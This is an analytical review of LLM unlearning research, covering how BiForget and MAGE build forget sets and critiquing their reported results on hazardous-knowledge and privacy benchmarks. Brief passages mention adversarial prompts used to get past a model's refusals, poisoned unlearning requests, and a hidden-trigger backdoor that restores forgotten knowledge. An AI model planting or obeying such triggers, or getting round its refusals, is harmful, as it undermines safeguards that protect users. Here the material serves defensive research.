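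Llama 3's biosecurity textbook was probably weak because of a fault in the text itself. A poor fit between the text and the target model is an unlikely explanation, because the text did just as badly on Mistral. A lack of knowledge is also unlikely, since Llama 3 answered 71.0 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning, compared with 67.5 per cent for Mistral. The problem is probably limited to this subject, because Llama 3's Harry Potter textbook worked well.

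The self-written textbooks may have been repetitive. This is plausible because the simpler GPT-4o-mini textbooks also did badly with RR on biosecurity, but Zhu and colleagues give no Self-BLEU figures for the self-written ones. Alternatively, Llama 3's safety training may have led it to refuse some requests or write only harmless generalities. That would explain why its textbooks did badly on biosecurity but not on Harry Potter, though the paper doesn't report any refusals or include samples of what Llama 3 wrote.

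Later results show that Llama 3 can write effective text on biosecurity. Xu and colleagues had the same model write a forget set using other prompts, some of them designed to get past its refusals. After unlearning with RMU, Llama 3's accuracy was 26.5 per cent with this set, 28.4 per cent with the expert set and 33.0 per cent with the GPT-4o-mini textbook. The gap was far wider with ELM, where accuracy was 29.3 per cent with Llama 3's own text and 60.2 per cent with the textbook. The textbook prompts had evidently failed to draw out knowledge that Llama 3 could express. It is less clear which change in the prompts mattered, because the new ones also asked for two or three sentences instead of whole chapters.

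## BiForget: seed lists, probing and a stopping rule

The prompts that got Llama 3 to write effective biosecurity text come from BiForget, a method Xu and colleagues published in January 2026. The target model writes the entire forget set from GPT-5's prompt templates. Unlike the textbook method of Zhu and colleagues, BiForget has a rule for when the set is large enough and a second stage to find knowledge that ordinary questions miss.

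### Domains, statements and the ideal forget set

Some unlearning requests name a whole domain, such as Harry Potter, whose contents nobody could list in full. Others list particular statements, such as "Ron is 16 years old." Xu and colleagues call these domain-level and instance-level forgetting, and BiForget has a separate procedure for each.

They also distinguish two forget sets. The real forget set $D_f^{\text{real}}$ contains only text from the training corpus $D$: every passage about the domain, or every exact copy of the statement. A model that has unlearned one wording may still give the fact in another, so the ideal forget set adds all the equivalent wordings:

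$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin D : x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f^{\text{real}}\},$$

where $x' \sim x$ means that the two texts carry the same information.

Taken literally, this definition fails for many requests about single statements. Suppose the request is to forget "Ron is 16 years old", but the corpus says only that Ron "had turned sixteen". The corpus contains no exact copy of the requested statement, so the real set is empty, and so is the ideal set, which is built from it. BiForget avoids this in practice by starting from the requested statement, whether or not it occurs in the corpus.

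Xu and colleagues also count logical consequences as equivalent wordings, which greatly broadens the unlearning request. For example, "Ron is 16 years old" implies that Ron is a teenager, which a model could have learned from many other passages.

### Generating the text

For a domain, the first stage works as follows:

1. Ask the target model for key concepts, facts, characters or events. Each of these is a seed.
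2. Insert each seed into a set of templates. One asks for the seed's significance in the domain, in two or three sentences.
3. Have the target model answer at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and keep the answers that belong to the domain.
4. At regular intervals, measure the diversity of the set. Stop when it has changed by less than 0.001 since the last check.

Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the more likely word has a probability of 0.91 at a temperature of 0.6 and 0.76 at 1.2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more rare answers and more mistakes.

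The seeds determine what the questions are about, and there may be only six of them. Xu and colleagues describe six seeds per round, but their pseudocode draws the list only once, before the first round. If the code does the same, all the questions in the first stage are about the same six topics, whereas Zhu and colleagues' outline had 800 points. A seed can cover several things, though. For example, one of the Harry Potter seeds lists the Philosopher's Stone, the Elder Wand and the Horcruxes.

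All three sentences in the published sample about Lord Voldemort describe him as a villain with followers called the Death Eaters, and all mention Harry Potter by name. Repetition like this helps cover different wordings of the same facts, but it adds very few new ones.

When the request consists of single statements, BiForget keeps each one and has the target model rephrase it from another perspective or in another style. Diversity usually levels off within one round, so a statement may get only one rephrasing. The model adds only new wording, so a fact missing from the request will also be missing from the forget set.

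### What the stopping rule measures

BiForget measures diversity with an embedding model, SimCSE. For $n$ texts with vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$, diversity is the average distance between pairs:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so identical texts have a distance of 0.

Average pairwise distance is a poor measure of whether the search is still finding new material. Suppose the set holds 500 texts, each with a different fact, and every pair is 0.5 apart. If the search adds 500 texts, each with a new fact and 0.5 from every other text, the average stays at 0.5. The rule then ends the search even though every added text contained a new fact.

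Adding exact copies of the first 500 texts would have almost the same effect. Only 500 of the 499,500 pairs would then have a distance of 0, so the average would fall to 0.4995, which is also a change of less than 0.001. The Vendi score, which *Reveal and Release* used, would stay the same after adding the copies but rise by about 41 per cent after adding the new facts.

At most, then, a levelling-off shows that these prompts are exhausted, because the same templates applied to the same seeds keep producing similar answers. Other prompts may still draw out more of what the model has learned. Xu and colleagues found that diversity levelled off within about 1,000 texts for Harry Potter, and they treat the resulting set as a good stand-in for the ideal one. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) generated more than 111,000 test cases from MUSE's Harry Potter material.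 Across MUSE's books and news articles, they found thousands of memorised items that earlier tests had missed.

Different prompts can also elicit different knowledge. Kim and colleagues note that a single query often fails to elicit everything a model has learned about a person, and *From Anchors to Supervision* uses related names and events as cues for facts that a direct request misses.

A better stopping rule would be based on how often each item has appeared. If many items have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used this idea to estimate how much a model had left unstated. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 3,000 times to name 50 diseases. It named 1,777 real diseases, and they estimated that it could name 7,564. For mathematical theorems, in a larger run, the figures were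 1,432 and 1,706. Even these estimates cover only what the same prompt would eventually produce.

### Filtering by Min-k% probability

BiForget's second stage adds 1,000 samples from adversarial prompts, which try to get past the model's refusals. It also asks the model for 1,000 question-answer pairs about the domain and keeps those with a high Min-k% probability, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation.

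Min-k% comes from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They wanted to tell whether a model had seen a given text in training, and reasoned that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words the model finds very improbable. Their score therefore ignores most of the text. If $S$ is the $k$ per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

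$$\text{Min-}k\%(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

BiForget uses $k=20$, so in a ten-token answer only the two least likely tokens count. The score is $(\log 0.5+\log 0.4)/2 = -0.80$ if their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and $-3.80$ if their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so they presumably average the probabilities themselves. The first answer then scores 0.45 and passes, while the second scores 0.03 and fails.

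The test is not very reliable even for its original purpose. Researchers grade such tests by AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues reached an average AUC of 0.72 in a comparison of old Wikipedia articles with new ones. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings.

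The test does much worse than guessing on text that the model wrote itself. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) had GPT-Neo continue Wikipedia passages from outside its training data, then compared the continuations with passages it had trained on. Min-k% had an AUC of 0.080, so in 92 per cent of comparisons it scored the continuation as more like training data than the actual training passage.

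This happens because a model generates text by choosing words to which it assigns high probability. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that, under idealised assumptions, the same test is best for detecting both training data and machine-written text. The test divides a text's probability under the model by its probability in human writing. Min-k% doesn't do this division, so the proof doesn't cover it, but in their experiments methods that did well at one task tended to do well at the other.

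BiForget's filter therefore keeps answers in which the model was never very unsure of any word. These answers may be worth forgetting, since users are likely to see them. But the score can't distinguish a memorised fact from a fluent invention, and it probably favours common knowledge. For example, the second-stage sample for cybersecurity is a question about fraudulent emails, with the answer "Phishing". The filter also only discards answers, so the prompts have to draw out any hidden knowledge.

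### Measuring the quality of the data

Xu and colleagues compare forget sets by size, diversity and relevance. They measure size in 128-token chunks. Their diversity score, remote-clique, also measures average distance, so it shares the stopping rule's weakness. For relevance, they take the texts closest to the name of the domain and measure the distance from the centre of those texts to the name, so lower is better.

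| Forget set | Chunks | Distance from domain name | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter: novels | 8,401 | 36.44 | 0.528 |
| Harry Potter: textbook | 20,806 | 48.11 | 0.532 |
| Harry Potter: BiForget | 4,122 | 14.94 | 0.582 |
| Biosecurity: experts | 24,453 | 44.40 | 0.137 |
| Biosecurity: BiForget | 9,196 | 19.86 | 0.363 |
| Cybersecurity: experts | 1,000 | 9.00 | 0.169 |
| Cybersecurity: BiForget | 9,403 | 49.37 | 0.324 |

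BiForget's Harry Potter set is half the size of the novels and less than half as far from the words "Harry Potter". By this measure, the novels are less relevant to Harry Potter than short summaries of them. The shorter distance is expected because the template puts the domain's name in the question and the model repeats it in the answer, while a page of the novels need not keep naming the series.

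The distances also come from t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and keeps neighbours together but can distort larger distances. Xu and colleagues checked the result with cosine similarity between the original vectors, where higher is better. BiForget still came first on Harry Potter, with 0.84 against 0.58 for the novels. On cybersecurity, the expert set's large lead in the table shrank to 0.80 against 0.76.

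Generating the Harry Potter set took about five hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor.

### Results on Harry Potter

The Harry Potter test uses a model that Lee and colleagues trained on the novels for MUSE, so researchers can compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the novels. Privacy leakage measures how differently the two models respond to a test for training data. Zero is ideal, and a negative score means the novels still look like training data. The methods marked "KL" add a term that keeps the model's predictions on retain text close to the originals. OBLIVIATE is an earlier unlearning method by some of the same researchers, with its own terms for limiting damage.

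| Method and forget set | Text reproduced | Book knowledge | Privacy leakage | Retained knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent, BiForget | 0 | 0 | −15.1 | 0 |
| NPO, BiForget | 0 | 0 | −18.9 | 0 |
| OBLIVIATE, BiForget | 0 | 0 | −7.6 | 15.6 |
| Gradient ascent + KL, novels | 11.2 | 10.1 | −39.0 | 12.0 |
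| Gradient ascent + KL, BiForget | 11.1 | 14.8 | −39.2 | 20.7 |
| NPO + KL, novels | 11.0 | 12.4 | −39.2 | 14.5 |
| NPO + KL, BiForget | 11.4 | 12.8 | −39.5 | 20.8 |

Xu and colleagues mark the lowest score for book knowledge as the best, but a model that had never read the Harry Potter novels would score 28.9. Three of the five BiForget runs reduced that score to 0, and their scores for retained knowledge fell to 0, 0 and 15.6. A model that can't answer any questions is useless, even if it has forgotten the novels. None of the BiForget runs kept even a third of the original score for retained knowledge.

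The retained knowledge in this test is also about Harry Potter. Lee and colleagues took it from a fan wiki because they wanted a model to forget the novels but keep what it had learned about them elsewhere. Under Xu and colleagues' definition of a domain, the model should forget the wiki too. MUSE therefore penalises a method that fulfils a domain-level request, and these scores don't measure how much general ability the models lost.

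BiForget preserves more than the novels or the textbook with both KL methods and with OBLIVIATE, but this may be because its set is smaller. In all three cases, the smallest set (BiForget) preserved the most and the largest (the textbook) the least. A smaller set means fewer training steps per pass, so if the number of passes was the same, the models trained on BiForget's text underwent less unlearning. A run on a random half of the novels would have tested this.

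The baseline is also weak. Lee and colleagues had already unlearned the novels from the same model with the same two KL methods. Their scores for retained knowledge were 37.2 with gradient ascent and 44.6 with NPO, against 12.0 and 14.5 in the newer runs. Their scores for book knowledge were 21.9 and 25.0, fairly near the retrained model's 28.9. These earlier runs come closer to the retrained model than BiForget does on everything except privacy leakage, where the scores are similar. Xu and colleagues say they followed the same settings, so the reason for the gap is unclear, though they may have trained longer.

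To see whether the second stage helps, they removed parts of it and unlearned with plain gradient ascent.

| Forget set | Privacy leakage |
| --- | --- |
| Full BiForget | −15.08 |
| Without adversarial prompts | −22.66 |
| Without Min-k% answers | −21.67 |
| Without either | −24.46 |

The second stage brought the privacy leakage score closer to zero, but not into the passing range of −5 to 5. It also added text, so the larger set could explain some of the improvement. The comparison uses the method that left no retained knowledge. With the three methods that left some, full BiForget had slightly worse privacy leakage than both the novels and the textbook. The leakage score is also based on Min-k%, the statistic that the second stage uses to select its text, so a different test for training data would have been more convincing.

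### Hazardous knowledge

The WMDP results are stronger. The table shows Llama 3's accuracy on the dangerous questions (25 per cent is chance) and on MMLU.

| Method and forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 71.1% | 47.2% | 63.8% |
| RMU, experts | 28.4% | 26.3% | 59.1% |
| RMU, BiForget | 26.5% | 28.6% | 62.7% |
| ELM, experts | 32.2% | 27.1% | 61.6% |
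| ELM, BiForget | 29.3% | 33.9% | 57.3% |
| OBLIVIATE, experts | 32.1% | 25.7% | 61.7% |
| OBLIVIATE, BiForget | 24.4% | 26.5% | 61.0% |

BiForget removed more biosecurity knowledge than the expert set with all three methods. With RMU, it also did less damage to general knowledge. This is probably the best evidence that a model's own text can replace an expert collection. With ELM, however, it lowered the MMLU score by over four points more than the expert set did, the largest drop of any forget set compared using that method.

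BiForget's lead over the textbook is harder to judge because the two teams evidently settled on different trade-offs between removing knowledge and preserving general ability. With RMU, the textbook reduced MMLU to 45.0 per cent in the BiForget paper's run. In Zhu and colleagues' own run, it did almost no general damage but removed less of the biosecurity knowledge.

On cybersecurity, the expert set did better with every method, but the gap was large only for ELM. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3 having less knowledge of cybersecurity and so generating a less faithful forget set. That explanation fits poorly with the argument for self-generated data. If the generated text matches the model's knowledge, gaps in that knowledge should not matter, because there is nothing there to unlearn.

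Their explanation could still be right if Llama 3 can recognise answers it can't produce, since a model may pick the right one of four choices from partial knowledge that would never appear in a written answer. The prompts may also be at fault. The cybersecurity sample from the first stage calls vulnerabilities "holes in the digital armor of an organization", and one of the seeds is little more than a definition of the field. A prompt that asks for the significance of such a topic in two or three sentences is unlikely to bring out technical detail. Xu and colleagues suggest giving the model worked examples from the domain, which would add work for each new domain.

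### Rephrased statements on TOFU

For single statements, Xu and colleagues compare TOFU's own question-answer pairs with a set that also contains the rephrasings. The figures show forget quality (the p-value from TOFU's test) when the target is 1 or 10 per cent of TOFU's fictitious authors.

| Method | 1%, original | 1%, with rephrasings | 10%, original | 10%, with rephrasings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
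| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Rephrasing raised forget quality in every case, and it hardly changed utility except with gradient ascent on the larger set. Several methods moved from below the 0.05 threshold to above it. This is more meaningful than the most striking result, OBLIVIATE's rise from 0.08 to 0.92, because OBLIVIATE was above the threshold both before and after rephrasing.

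Even that doesn't guarantee a usable model. On the 10 per cent task, gradient ascent with rephrasings passed with a score of 0.06, but its utility was only 0.08. The set with rephrasings is also about twice as large as the original, and there was no control run with each original pair repeated, so some of the gain could come from more training on the same facts.

### The argument for letting the target model write

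Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer text generated by the target model. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the training text to be forgotten and $q$ the distribution of the generated text, with $g_f$ and $g_q$ the average gradients of the loss on each. Ideally the two gradients would be equal, so that the first unlearning step would be the same on either text.

They assume that similar texts have similar gradients: if two texts are a distance $d$ apart, their gradients differ by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. Now pair each generated text with a training text. The two average gradients can't differ by more than the average difference within the pairs, which is at most $L$ times the average distance within them. The Wasserstein distance $W(q,p_f)$ is this average distance under the best possible pairing, so

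$$\lVert g_q - g_f\rVert \le L\,W(q,p_f).$$

This part is correct. They then compare the target model's text, $q_M$, with text from another model, $q_T$. They take it that

$$W(q_M,p_f)\le W(q_T,p_f),$$

and conclude that the target model's text gives a gradient at least as close to the ideal one.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the Wasserstein distances only set upper bounds on the two errors, and the error with the smaller bound can still be the larger one.

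A small example shows how this could happen with forget data. Suppose each text is a point on a line and its gradient equals its position, so $L=1$. All the training text to be forgotten lies at 0, so the ideal gradient is 0. All of the target model's text lies at 1. Half of the other model's text lies at −2 and half at 2.

| Writer | Wasserstein distance (limit on the error) | Average gradient | Actual error |
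| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other model | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The target model's text is closer, but it always deviates in the same direction. The other model's deviations cancel out, so its average gradient is exactly right. A target model could have this consistent bias if it wrote everything in the same bland style.

The assumption that the target model's text is closer is also unproved. Xu and colleagues argue that the target model learned from the training corpus and the other model did not, but the other model may well have been trained on the same books. The target model also learned from everything else in the corpus, and answers to BiForget's templates read like an encyclopaedia rather than a novel.

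Xu and colleagues report that using BiForget's text as the forget set preserves retained knowledge better than using the novels themselves. If so, the advantage must come from something that the argument for matching the training text leaves out, since the novels' Wasserstein distance from $p_f$ is already zero.

They support this with one experiment. Three models each wrote a Harry Potter set with BiForget's prompts, and the distance from the domain name was 14.94 for the target model, 18.01 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 19.74 for Qwen2.5-14B. They predicted this order, but the gap between the first two is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 2.76 across random seeds for the target model's set. The distance also has little to do with $p_f$. The novels, the text to be forgotten, scored 36.44, worse than all three sets.

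Xu and colleagues did not report unlearning results for the other two models' text, so it is unclear whether a smaller distance leads to better forgetting. Zhu and colleagues did test unlearning when they compared textbook writers, and their results were mixed.

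## MAGE: following associations outward from a name

BiForget's topics are fixed once it has its list of seeds. *From Anchors to Supervision* introduced MAGE (Memory-Graph Guided Erasure) in April 2026, which uses the model's answers to choose further prompts. It starts with a name, picks out the people, works, places and dates that recur in the answers, and prompts the model to explain how each relates to the target. This produces a graph of associations, which the researchers turn into questions for the model to forget.

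### Why the requester gives only a name

Someone who wants a model to forget her gives MAGE her name and, if the name is ambiguous, a short description. She submits no other text, mainly for security reasons. Submitted text could leak, a risk that Jin and colleagues had already raised. A provider also can't easily check what a long document covers, so a request might contain other people's data and make the model forget those people too.

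The text could also contain a hidden attack. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes requests padded with common, harmless words. The model learns to associate those words with forgetting, and then gives worse answers to ordinary users whose prompts contain them. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) studied attacks on image models in which the requests contained slightly altered training images. None of the six verification schemes it tested could filter out these requests without severely affecting legitimate ones.

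MAGE blocks attacks of this kind because the requester writes none of the training text, but it would not stop every attack the researchers cite. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that an unlearned model can recover the forgotten knowledge when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. The attacker in that paper is whoever runs the unlearning, so limiting what users submit would not prevent the attack.

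Unlearning from a name alone can also do harm. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that removing one entity can damage the model's knowledge of another entity that nobody named, because the two share internal representations. An attacker could exploit this with requests that look legitimate, and it can also happen by accident. The two entities may have no obvious connection, so checking the name would not reveal the problem.

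MAGE also creates a new privacy risk. Its graph records what the model outputs about a person, and the researchers suggest reusing it for later unlearning runs and evaluations. A provider that keeps the graph holds much the same sort of information the requester wanted removed.

### Building the graph

MAGE prompts the model to write 5 to 10 short statements about the target from its own knowledge. It repeats this prompt $N=10$ times and extracts the names, dates and other entities from each answer. An item's score is the share of answers that mention it:

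$$s(v)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big[v\in\text{Entities}(y_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that answer mentions $v$ and 0 otherwise. Mentioning an item twice in one answer doesn't raise its score. The researchers call the score memorization strength, and they keep items that reach a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.2 for the famous people in RWKU and 0.3 for the invented authors in TOFU.

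Each item that passes becomes the starting point for another ten answers. The prompt is now about how the item relates to the target, which keeps the search focused on the target. For example, if the target is Taylor Swift and the item is New York, the prompt is about her connection to the city rather than New York in general. The search goes two steps from the name for RWKU and three for TOFU.

MAGE draws a link from each starting point $u$ to each item $v$ that its answers brought up. The weight of the link is

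$$w(u,v)=\frac{c(u,v)}{\sum_{v'}c(u,v')},$$

where $c(u,v)$ counts how often $v$ came up in answers about $u$. The weights of all the links leaving $u$ therefore add up to 1.

Suppose that, of ten answers about Taylor Swift, six mention only the song "Blank Space", three only "Shake It Off" and one only "Style". With a threshold of 0.2, MAGE drops "Style", which scores 0.1. The two remaining songs have nine mentions in total, so their links have weights of $6/9=0.667$ and $3/9=0.333$.

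### Sampling paths

To choose what to write questions about, MAGE takes random walks through the graph, starting from the target. The probability of stepping from $u$ to $v$ is

$$p(v\mid u)\propto w(u,v)\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{vis}(v)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\text{vis}(v)$ is the number of times earlier walks visited $v$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1. A larger value would push the walks harder towards items they have rarely visited.

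In the example, the first walk goes to "Blank Space" with probability two thirds. After that visit, MAGE halves the song's weight to 0.333, which equals the weight of "Shake It Off", so the next walk is equally likely to go to either song.

| Song | Mentions | Score | Link weight | Chance on first walk | Chance after one visit to "Blank Space" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Blank Space" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 67% | 50% |
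| "Shake It Off" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 33% | 50% |
| "Style" | 1 | 0.1 | dropped | – | – |

The researchers say that items appear in the sampled paths roughly in proportion to how strongly the model remembers them. The formula actually evens things out more than that. In the long run, an item's share of visits, $f$, settles where $f\propto w/f^{\alpha}$, so

$$f\propto w^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the share is proportional to the square root of the weight, so "Blank Space" would get about 59 per cent of the visits instead of 67. This is probably an improvement, since the forget set needs rarely mentioned facts too.

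MAGE then discards any path whose links have an average weight below 0.3. As published, this filter is harder to defend, because it favours parts of the graph with few branches, however well the model has memorised the rest. The weights of the links leaving an item add up to 1, so they shrink as the model's answers include more things. Suppose all ten answers about a singer include the same ten facts. Each fact gets the highest possible score, 1.0, but each link has a weight of only 0.1. A two-link path that starts with one of these facts passes the filter only if its other link has a weight of at least 0.5.

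### Turning links into questions

For each pair of neighbouring items on a path, the model writes one sentence connecting them to the target, or answers "UNKNOWN" if it isn't confident that the connection is real. It then turns the sentence into a question whose answer is the target. The paper's example is a question about which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, with the answer "Taylor Swift". The unlearning loss is computed only on the words of the answer.

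The published instructions conflict on this point. The prompt for writing questions requires the question to include the target's name, which would reveal the answer in the example. Presumably, the researchers used a different version of the prompt or the model didn't always comply.

Making the target the answer may also limit what the model forgets. Training a model not to answer "Taylor Swift" when asked who released "Blank Space" may not stop it from naming the song when asked what Taylor Swift released in 2014. Because every answer is the same name, the model could also lower the name's probability in general without forgetting the facts about the person. Reporting results separately for test questions whose answer is the name would help show how much this matters.

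MAGE makes a neighbour set in a similar way. It starts from items with strong links to the target, rejects any path that passes through the target, and writes questions whose answers are those other items. One example question asks about a song by a British artist, and the answer is Ed Sheeran. During unlearning, the model is trained to preserve these answers. The set can only protect items that appeared in the model's output when it was prompted about the target, so it would probably miss the seemingly unrelated entities that Li, Zhu and colleagues worry about.

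MAGE's neighbour set helped only slightly more than Wikipedia text. The neighbour score was 0.690 before unlearning. After gradient difference, it fell to 0.584 with MAGE's set and 0.564 with Wikipedia text. With a term that limits changes in the model's predictions, it fell to 0.616 and 0.603 respectively. In both cases, the drop was only about 15 per cent smaller with MAGE's set.

### Results on famous people

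The main RWKU test uses Llama-2-7B-Chat and averages results over eight people. The comparison includes DirectQA and ELUDe, a collection of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages. The researchers kept the learning rate the same for every forget set and adjusted the number of passes so that the runs had about the same number of training steps. Differences in the results therefore can't be explained by larger sets getting more training, as they might be in several earlier comparisons.

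The forget and neighbour scores are ROUGE-L recall, reported here on a scale from 0 to 1. TriviaQA tests whether the model can answer general knowledge questions in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice.

| Method and forget data | Target ↓ | Neighbours ↑ | TriviaQA ↑ | MMLU ↑ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.424 |
| Gradient ascent, DirectQA | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.464 | 0.420 |
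| Gradient ascent, ELUDe | 0.570 | 0.654 | 0.323 | 0.417 |
| Gradient ascent, MAGE | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.296 | 0.413 |
| NPO, DirectQA | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.466 | 0.421 |
| NPO, ELUDe | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.153 | 0.398 |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 | 0.412 |

MAGE removed more than either alternative with both methods, and DirectQA removed almost nothing. MAGE's lead over ELUDe is a success for self-generated data, since ELUDe used both Wikipedia and a much stronger model.

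The claim that MAGE preserves utility is much weaker. Under NPO, the score for target facts fell by 51 per cent, the neighbour score by 41 per cent and the TriviaQA score by 59 per cent, so the model lost proportionally more general knowledge than knowledge about the people it was supposed to forget. MMLU hardly changed, perhaps because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one.

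The researchers also write that MAGE forgets more than DirectQA "with comparable utility retention". Utility retention was not comparable for NPO, where MAGE scored 0.166 on TriviaQA and DirectQA scored 0.466. It is fairer to say that MAGE did about as much damage as ELUDe, which scored 0.153 on TriviaQA and somewhat higher on neighbours.

Gradient ascent was more selective than NPO. Its target score fell by 0.090 more than its neighbour score, compared with a difference of 0.063 for NPO. NPO's better forgetting score of 0.330 therefore reflects more damage overall.

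MAGE's questions may explain part of the loss on TriviaQA because, like many TriviaQA questions, they are short quiz questions with a name as the answer. Earlier work on facts such as the capital of France found that unlearning disrupts other facts with the same form. If that happened here, the neighbour set, which trains the model to keep answering similar questions, should have helped. But the TriviaQA score fell to 0.247 with gradient difference, lower than with gradient ascent alone, although the two runs used different learning rates.

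On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, MAGE with NPO lowered the target score from 0.695 to 0.531 and the neighbour score only slightly, from 0.604 to 0.592. But the TriviaQA score fell from 0.399 to 0.164, so the forgetting was not precise. A test limited to closely related facts would not have shown this drop.

Standard tests can also miss a lot of other damage. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko et al. (2025) generated test questions that the original model could answer. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7 per cent of them. Ko et al. did not test MAGE, but their results are a reason not to rely on a stable MMLU score.

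The forgetting was also uneven. With gradient ascent, MAGE lowered the score on plain questions from 0.672 to 0.429, but on fill-in-the-blank sentences only from 0.679 to 0.637. The model also predicted passages about the targeted people about as well as before. Its average loss on them rose from 1.91 to 1.99, hardly more than the rise from 2.04 to 2.10 on unrelated passages.

### Results on invented authors

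For TOFU, the researchers unlearned two authors, 1 per cent of the total, with 20 questions each. TOFU is the harder test for MAGE because the model learned about each author only from a short profile, so MAGE has few associations to follow. The retained-author and real-author scores each combine answer probability, ROUGE-L and accuracy.

| Method and forget data | Probability of true answers ↓ | ROUGE-L ↓ | Forget quality ↑ | Retained authors ↑ | Real authors ↑ | Overall utility ↑ |
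| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.001 | 0.713 | 0.167 | 0.628 |
| Gradient ascent, TOFU's own | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.192 | 0.331 |
| Gradient ascent, DirectQA | 0.426 | 0.452 | 0.029 | 0.538 | 0.083 | 0.578 |
| Gradient ascent, MAGE | 0.149 | 0.450 | 0.054 | 0.445 | 0.005 | 0.516 |
| NPO, TOFU's own | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.295 |
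| NPO, DirectQA | 0.439 | 0.493 | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.082 | 0.574 |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.073 | 0.249 | 0.097 | 0.261 | 0.038 | 0.395 |

TOFU's own forget set still works best for forgetting, though it has the advantage of containing the test questions. After gradient ascent, the model that unlearned MAGE's data still reproduced 45 per cent of the reference answers' wording, compared with 7 per cent for the model that unlearned TOFU's. MAGE's data did better with one of the four unlearning methods, gradient ascent with a limit on changed predictions, where the probability of the true answers ended at 0.158 with MAGE's data and 0.471 with TOFU's.

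MAGE's lead over DirectQA is clear in the probabilities but not in forget quality. With 40 questions, the statistical test can produce only a limited set of p-values. The values 0.029 and 0.054 are adjacent in that set, as are 0.054 and 0.097, so under both methods MAGE beats DirectQA by the smallest difference the test can show.

The overall utility scores don't fit the scores for real authors, though they look reassuring. Ma and colleagues used the same kind of score for each group of questions, and for their starting model the overall score is exactly the harmonic mean of the three group scores. For MAGE with gradient ascent, the harmonic mean is about 0.005, not the reported 0.516, because real authors score 0.005 and world facts 0.002.

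The two teams probably calculated probability differently, because Ma and colleagues' starting model scored 0.589 on real authors, compared with 0.167 here. The lower figure makes sense if it is the raw probability of the correct answer, whereas the overall score may compare that answer with a few wrong ones.

If so, gradient ascent with MAGE's data made correct answers about real authors roughly 40 times less probable, though the model could still often rank them above the wrong options. The raw probability may also fall because the model words its answers differently, so the drop doesn't prove that it lost the knowledge. But a drop that large on authors unrelated to the request is hard to call preserved utility. TOFU's own forget set did more damage than MAGE's data to answers about the other invented authors, but none to answers about real ones.

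### How much the graph recovers

The researchers checked MAGE's forget set against the true profile of one TOFU author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 when the recovered values match the profile exactly.

| Attribute | Recovered by MAGE | F1, MAGE | F1, DirectQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birthplace | Kuwait City | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Gender | nothing | 0 | 0 |
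| Birth year | 1956 (correct), 1931 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Genre | French literature (correct), literary fiction | 0.67 | 0 |
| Award | Prix Goncourt | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parents' jobs | nothing | 0 | 0.80 |
| Books mentioned often | both titles, one invented | 0.80 | 0 |
| Books mentioned once | one of two titles, three invented | 0.33 | 0 |

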